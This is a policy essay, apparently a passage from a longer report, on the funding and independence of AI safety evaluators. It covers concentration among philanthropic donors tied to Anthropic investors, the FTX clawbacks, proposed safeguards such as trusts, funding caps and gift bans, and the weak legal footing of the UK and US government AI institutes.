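An evaluator or research institute could use the same approach, since its costs are closer to the Guardian's than to Anthropic's. A donor could give the organization's reserve to a separate trust that appoints the organization's research director and must pay salaries if a funder withdraws after an unwelcome report. For an institute the size of the earlier example, the trust would need about $12 million to replace all income for a year. The trust's purpose clause should include the evaluator's right to publish, so that the trustees can't give it up the way the Scott trustees gave up the Observer. If the trust doesn't fill a vacancy within a fixed time, an outside body such as a court or another charity should make the appointment. If the trust is a charity, the state's attorney general can step in when the trustees neglect their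 duty, a protection that the journalists at the Observer did not have.

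## Safety nonprofits that depend on a few donors

Few AI safety nonprofits have an endowment like the Guardian's. They depend on grants, mostly from a handful of very rich people, several of whom bought shares in Anthropic when it was a startup. In November 2022 one of the field's biggest donors, the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed within days, and some of its grantees had to return money. Anthropic's founders and staff are about to become a much larger source of donations, because they plan to give away a good part of what they gained from the company's listing.

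### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The sums in the table come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people looking for grants, and the table adds each funder's connection to an AI company.

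| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donor |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led the 2021 round |
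| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in the 2021 round under an earlier name |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt invested in the 2021 round |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it |

Including a few smaller funders, the 2025 total comes to about $550 million. Coefficient supplied roughly 73 percent of it, Longview 11 percent and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 6 percent. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 56 percent, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing fast. These figures are best guesses, and some dollars are counted twice because funders also give to each other. The figures exclude governments and the AI companies' own research budgets.

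*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates a much lower share for Coefficient, 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding since 2017, or about $336 million. But it also gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011, which can't be right. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports a total of $7 billion. Coefficient's public AI grants in 2025 alone exceeded $336 million, so the higher share is the better guide to current funding.

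Coefficient Giving conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it accounted for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group whose request for $1 million Coefficient had turned down, described the market as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

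### Two sets of accounts

Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, depends on large grants, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
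| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $25 million, or about 70 percent of the $35.3 million in contributions that Redwood reported over these four years. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) lists one of these grants, $5.3 million in June 2023, which was more than half of that year's contributions.

The 2024 figure is probably less alarming than it looks. American nonprofits generally record a grant in full when the donor commits to it, so one large grant can make one year look rich and the next look poor. Redwood had also become smaller, and four of its best-paid researchers left during 2023. Its savings would have covered more than two further years at the 2024 rate of spending. Then, in November 2025, Coefficient gave it $36 million, about 12 times what it had spent in 2024. With that much money, Redwood can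 risk annoying OpenAI, but it would find it much harder to risk annoying Coefficient.

Redwood's funder, Open Philanthropy, also used to help govern it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was Redwood's treasurer and sat on its board until November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, stayed on the board until August 2024. A funder with a seat on the board can steer an organization without making any threats, so Redwood is better placed to stay independent now that both have left.

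FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, limits income from for-profit AI developers, including charities acting on their behalf, to 10 percent of the yearly total. The page sets no limit on what one philanthropist can give. In January 2026, the group announced its funding commitments for the previous year in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a single Open Philanthropy grant accounted for $28.7 million, spread over three years. Unless the total was well above $30 million, one funder supplied at least nine-tenths of it. Another supporter, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also receives money from Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy).

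### The indirect tie to Anthropic

In 2025 about 86 percent of the grants came from funders whose main backers had invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. Some of those backers may have sold their shares since. But a nonprofit whose funding cap treats investors in the same company as one funder might have to count Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences together.

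Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient's grants since then, but also no mechanism that would prevent it. One easy precommitment would be a published rule excluding people with close family at an AI company from decisions about that company's evaluators.

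Tallinn's case is harder to judge. He owns shares in Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the scoring method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which an evaluator protecting its donor's investment would be unlikely to do. Still, SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest, so its readers have to find out about Tallinn's shares elsewhere.

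Bak-Coleman anticipated the defense that donors can move their Anthropic shares into a charitable vehicle, but this leaves a financial problem as well as one of appearances. If a foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away a tenth of its assets each year, its annual grants fall from $100 million to $50 million when the share price halves. The evaluators it funds therefore benefit from a high share price, even though the donor no longer does personally.

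### November 2022

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on AI and pandemics. Its money came from the head of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues. FTX was also one of Anthropic's largest investors, with a stake of about $500 million.

On November 10, while FTX customers were unable to withdraw their deposits, the fund's team resigned together and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Groups that had hired staff or signed leases because they expected a grant no longer had a donor they could hold to its promise.

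Some groups that had already received their money were in trouble too. American bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before filing for bankruptcy, even if the recipient did nothing wrong, because the company got nothing of value in return.

| Recipient | Money from FTX | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, where METR began | $1.25 million | It announced that it would return the grant, which it thought belonged morally to FTX's customers or creditors |
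| Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several others | $26.8 million | It agreed in 2023 to pay the estate everything it had received in 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | The estate asked a court in 2023 for permission to demand its records |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong | Almost $5 million | The estate demanded the money back |

A group that had spent its grant on salaries had to repay it from savings or from other donors' gifts. A charter lock or a refusal policy aimed at AI companies would not have helped, because nobody was trying to influence these groups. A funding cap or a larger reserve would have limited the damage.

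Open Philanthropy, the remaining large donor, invited some of FTX's former grantees to apply, but it paused most new commitments in its programs on long-term risks while it reconsidered how much it could spend. Its wealth had shrunk that year with the price of Facebook's shares. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that FTX's collapse removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants and left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

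Jeff Kaufman, who directs a team at the nonprofit SecureBio, has argued that Anthropic's money will be safer. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports his view that nobody could claw back donations employees had made from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry crashed. That seems right for money already given, though a crash would still wipe out much of what employees had promised but not yet paid.

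### A donor that changed its mind

A donor can withdraw without going bankrupt. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work, though it had no financial trouble. Moskovitz mentioned the risk to his reputation and his limited attention. Lightcone, which already faced the claim from FTX's estate, lost its largest funder as a result and asked the public for $3 million to keep going.

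*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* describes other funding gaps, including most research on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave. The gaps also included some think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear influenced by an American organization. In 2025 Coefficient Giving added that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but did not suit Good Ventures.

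Moskovitz was entitled to do this, and a donor who had to fund everything forever would never start. But the effect on the grantee is much the same whether a donor leaves out of displeasure, boredom or bankruptcy. Even if no one intended to punish a finding, the groups that remain will learn which subjects are safe to work on.

The break had ended by 2026, when Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, announced a new grant program with money from Moskovitz, Tallinn and others. Coefficient has moved toward starting organizations itself. According to its hiring post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff look for a gap, recruit a founder and help set up a group to fill it, and they closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. Coefficient expects each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. An evaluator started this way may be excellent, but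 it will probably share its funder's view of what needs checking.

### The money from the listings

Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its stock, worth about $75 billion, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

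Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, bases his forecast of about $40 billion a year in new giving on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She thought the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and Berger assumes that donors will spend a tenth of that each year. The resulting $37 billion is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. Giving would be about half that if donors paid out only the roughly 5 percent a year that foundations normally must. OpenAI has also not listed yet, and donors can easily postpone their pledges.

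Even so, a very small share of this money would transform the field of AI safety. With 1.5 percent of $37 billion, AI safety groups would get $555 million a year, as much as all their philanthropic funders gave in 2025. They may get less than that, because AI workers also give to other causes. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a gift to improve the lives of farm animals, and many Anthropic employees favor global health.

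Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and described its prospective Anthropic donors as a collection of individuals. But those individuals' wealth depends on the same share price. A serious accident could raise the demand for outside evaluators while cutting the value of the shares that fund them.

The OpenAI Foundation is more directly connected to its company. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but plans to spend at least $1 billion on all its causes in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs its program on AI resilience, which covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. Its grant to the Youth AI Safety Institute did not prevent a damning report on ChatGPT. An evaluator should still treat its grants as OpenAI money, since most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. FAR.AI's cap might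 cover such a grant, but only if the foundation counts as acting "on behalf of" OpenAI. FAR.AI could settle that question now by naming the foundation in its policy.

### Will the donors agree with one another?

Bak-Coleman mapped the staff and funding ties of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and some of those ties are between the evaluators themselves. For instance, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with oil investors' charities paying the environmental inspectors. The comparison is a fair test of how the arrangement looks, but it fits the motives of AI donors less well, since several of them were funding work on AI risks before Anthropic existed.

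Other critics worry about Anthropic employees choosing which safety groups to fund. Even a thousand employees giving separately may well favor groups that test models over groups that want companies to stop building them, because they share an employer, many friends and often advisers. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, quotes a forum comment that such donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them." Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic. Coefficient may instead have thought the campaign ineffective, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless grantmakers publish their reasons.

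Jaan Tallinn is the best counterexample. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and his priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, is set to fall from 6 percent of the field's grants to less than 2 percent, so his dissent will have less influence. Over the next few years, researchers should be able to check whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than groups whose tests inform the companies' voluntary policies.

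Defenders also say that no other money was available. Berger told Smith that Redwood's kind of work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support," and he is probably right, since governments were late to fund it and companies have little reason to pay for their own critics. This justifies taking the money, but it is not a reason against attaching better terms to it.

### Better terms

An endowment would give the most protection. At a yearly payout of 4 percent, Redwood would have needed a $73 million endowment to cover its 2024 spending, twice its latest grant. One year of Coefficient's AI budget could endow 13 groups of that size. But an endowed institute that does poor work can carry on for decades, and a donor who expects dangerous AI within a few years wants the money spent now. A fund meant to run out would be a sensible compromise. Spread over ten years, $36 million provides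 $3.6 million a year even if it earns no interest. A donor giving AI shares should let the recipient sell them at once, so that the fund's value doesn't depend on the industry's.

Multi-year grants are cheaper, but they protect the grantee less as they run out. FAR.AI will have three years of support at the start of its grant and none at the end, when it has to ask for more. The donor could instead add another year of funding each year, so that if it decided to stop, FAR.AI would still have two years to find a replacement. The FTX grants are a reason to ask for the money early, since a promise from a bankrupt donor is worth little. But a grantee may have to return even money it has already received if the donor was insolvent when it paid.

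According to Coefficient Giving (CG), many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their funding from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. This makes small independent gifts unusually valuable. The same preference can leave a group short of money, because other funding, according to a CG hiring post, "is scarcer than CG money." New donors also don't help much if they all take the same advice. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and herself in 2025, which made the field less dependent on one fortune but not on Coefficient's grantmakers.

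An evaluator could, at little expense, publish each large donor's share of its income and whether that donor, or a foundation the donor controls, owns stock in a company the evaluator tests. It could report amounts in wide bands, such as under $1 million, $1 million to $100 million, and above $100 million. Transluce already reports the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies' employees, but not what its other donors own. Disclosure won't stop a donor from exerting pressure, but it helps readers see where pressure might come from.

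Refusing gifts from company staff, as METR does, goes further, but few groups have followed. In March 2026 Transformer found that Epoch AI accepted money from AI companies, and that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does not accept such gifts. A ban may not be worth the lost donations for a group that does general research, but a group that assesses Anthropic would undermine its purpose by taking large sums from Anthropic's staff.

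A ban has a gap if employees give through Coefficient or Longview, which choose the grantees. METR's rule covers donations that employees direct, but an employee who gives $5 million to a general AI safety fund has not chosen which groups receive it. Grantmakers could close the gap by keeping this money in a separate account and paying evaluators only from their other funds.

Safety nonprofits have a few months to decide which donations they will refuse. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. A nonprofit that publishes its rules this winter gives up money that nobody has offered yet, but by summer the same rules could require it to return donations that already fund salaries.

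## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

A government can pay evaluators out of taxes, so they don't depend on AI companies or on donors who own shares in those companies. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. No law established either one, so either government can change its institute's name, work and leaders without asking the legislature. By late 2026 the British institute was growing and still publishing, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped releasing its reports.

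### Two institutes without a statute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute around the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a task force his government had set up that spring with £100 million. The task force had already changed its name, and the chair of a House of Lords committee remarked on its "continual name changes", according to the UK Parliament transcript of a hearing. The institute tests AI models and advises ministers, but it cannot regulate anyone. It began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

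The US Commerce Department created its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) just after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute got its first director in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release.

The Treasury sets the total budget for the British institute's department, Parliament votes on it, and ministers decide how much the institute receives. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, probably about twice its annual budget. The American body depends on a yearly vote in Congress, which allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). METR reported seven times that amount in donor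 commitments over six months.

### New names and new work

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's original plans had included harms to society such as bias.

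Parliament did not vote on the change. Kyle wrote to both Houses about the renamed institute and warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore kept its work on loss of control of AI, which matters most to many safety researchers.

Kyle influenced the institute by deciding which questions it should study, and those no longer include how far leading models discriminate against job applicants. There is no sign that he asked it to alter a finding.

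The American changes went further. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign rules he considered a needless burden on American companies.

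That September the center published a harsh evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The evaluation may well have been right, but it suited Lutnick, so it doesn't show that the center could have published something he disliked.

### The American center in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." NIST's web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

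*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a November 8 Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes more serious changes. The center hired a director in April, and he was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

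That last claim comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some people quoted in the report hope that being closer to Trump will bring the center more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the AI industry. As long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell which group is right.

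The White House has also kept secret the government's rules for reviewing powerful models before release. The rules are voluntary and follow from an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, officials finished the framework on August 1 and previewed it to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. An earlier version would have required a 90-day review, but the final one asks for 30 days.

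Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the document. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, structure and requirements. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, has sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act.

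The best argument for secrecy is that a published framework would show an attacker what the government does not check. The Next Web answers that the government could publish who reviews a model, and on what timetable, without publishing the tests. That seems right to me. The secrecy also makes it harder to protect the center's independence, because outsiders cannot complain that officials broke a rule that was never published.

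### How the institutes compare with insulated bodies

The Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau both have more legal protection than either institute, but the bureau's protection failed once the president could freely choose its director.

| | Federal Reserve | Consumer bureau | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Congress | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision |
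| Leader's term | 14 years for governors | 5 years | None set by law | None set by law |
| Removal | Only for cause | At will since 2020 | Ordinary civil service rules | At will in practice |
| Money | Its own income | Formula, if the director asks | Ministers' share of a department's budget | Yearly vote of up to $10 million |
| Freedom to publish | Sets its own calendar | May testify to Congress without White House approval | No legal right | No legal right |

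In either country, a minister or cabinet secretary could announce in a single morning that the institute will be renamed, given a narrower remit and stopped from publishing. Dismissing the institute's head would take longer in Britain, where civil service rules give officials some protection, but a minister could move the work to another unit instead.

The deterrent to such changes is mostly political, and it is stronger in Britain because both parties that have governed since 2023 claim some credit for the institute. In a June 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a Conservative peer praised the institute as something "we set up and the current Government have retained." A minister who closed it would be attacked by both parties. In the United States, Trump's supporters associate the original institute with Biden, so Lutnick could expect praise for changing it.

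No outsider can go to court to restore a remit that a minister has dropped. Legislators can ask questions, but they may wait for answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the director of the British institute, Byrne (2026) complained that a meeting members of Parliament (MPs) had requested almost two months earlier was still unconfirmed. The institute gave evidence to Liam Byrne's committee in October. Members of Congress could at least notice that the American center had stopped publishing its reports.

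Neither institute could operate without its government's money, because neither has its own income or a reserve. The American center would probably have trouble paying for serious tests of several companies' models even with its full $10 million.

Work that an institute has already released is harder to take back. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its toolkit for testing models, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations. Other evaluators could keep using these tools even if a minister shut the institute.

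### What closeness to government brings

The British institute has tested more than 30 models with the companies' cooperation, and it can do work that private evaluators would struggle to do. It works with the national security community, according to the AI minister's written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is easier for staff who are allowed to see classified information about them.

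The institute's findings also reach people with power. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had previously tested. The government cited this finding in an open letter to business leaders, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes.

The AI Security Institute kept publishing after its renaming, and some of its findings were uncomfortable for the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared in December 2025. The accompanying UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. It also reported progress, since finding a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules took only minutes with an older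 model and several hours with a newer one. In June 2026 the institute released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. That has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, so not all of the institute's work was confined to security after the renaming.

On November 29, 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn that on the current course AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," though they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. An institute at arm's length from government might have waited weeks for the prime minister's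 attention.

But the letter is weak evidence that the institute can publish whatever it likes. Burnham himself announced that he would release it, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, so the warning helped him. A harder test would be whether the institute could publish a finding that embarrassed the government, for instance that a model the government had bought for public services was unsafe.

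Being part of a government doesn't guarantee access to models either. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On October 12 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to examine models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

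### Attempts to give them a legal basis

The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to put the British institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government has not done so. In September 2026 Narayan told Byrne only that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration."

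The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making the UK's AI institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but not a regulator. The paper warns that the institute would lose companies' trust if it had the power to punish them. Byrne's committee thinks decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, which answers to Parliament. The two positions are compatible if the institute publishes its findings and ministers decide how to respond.

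Britain already has a model for an independent AI institute in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts. Chancellors would often like those forecasts to be more optimistic. A 2011 law gives the office complete discretion over how it does its job and requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year. The Chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. A similar law for the AI institute should also give it the right to test models, because companies could otherwise refuse it access.

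In the United States, the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would write the center into law and rename it again. If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center alone. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the right figure became clearer. Congress would still have to vote the money each year, whichever amount the bill authorized.

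Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would write existing AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years. If the override covered laws like the one in Illinois that requires outside audits, the center would gain legal security, but independent evaluators would lose a law that requires their work.

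Protecting the center's director would be harder. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) calls for a new AI commission with about five members, but he thinks it unlikely that Congress could make it independent after the Supreme Court's rulings on the president's power to remove officials. He suggests that a president might publicly agree to remove its members only for cause, though he admits that no court could enforce that promise. Britain's Parliament faces no such obstacle, but a later Parliament could repeal any protection it passed.

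### Public money is a funder's money

The British institute also supports work outside government. METR lists it among its supporters, and DSIT told MPs that the institute hosted the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which outside scientists wrote. A minister who can redirect the institute could also redirect its grants. Under a 2017 law, ministers must respect the principle that researchers are the best judges of individual proposals when they fund Britain's main research agency, but the law doesn't cover the institute's own grants.

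Companies supply some of the money behind such grants. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. A group that refuses company money should therefore ask which fund an institute's grant comes from.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the institute tests. A government that needs these credits for its defenses against disease has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies, and the institute depends on that government for its budget.

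An evaluator that caps its funding from any one source should apply the cap to governments too, and count all the departments of one government as a single funder. Multi-year grants are as useful from a government as from a private donor, since a minister can change a government institute's priorities in a day.
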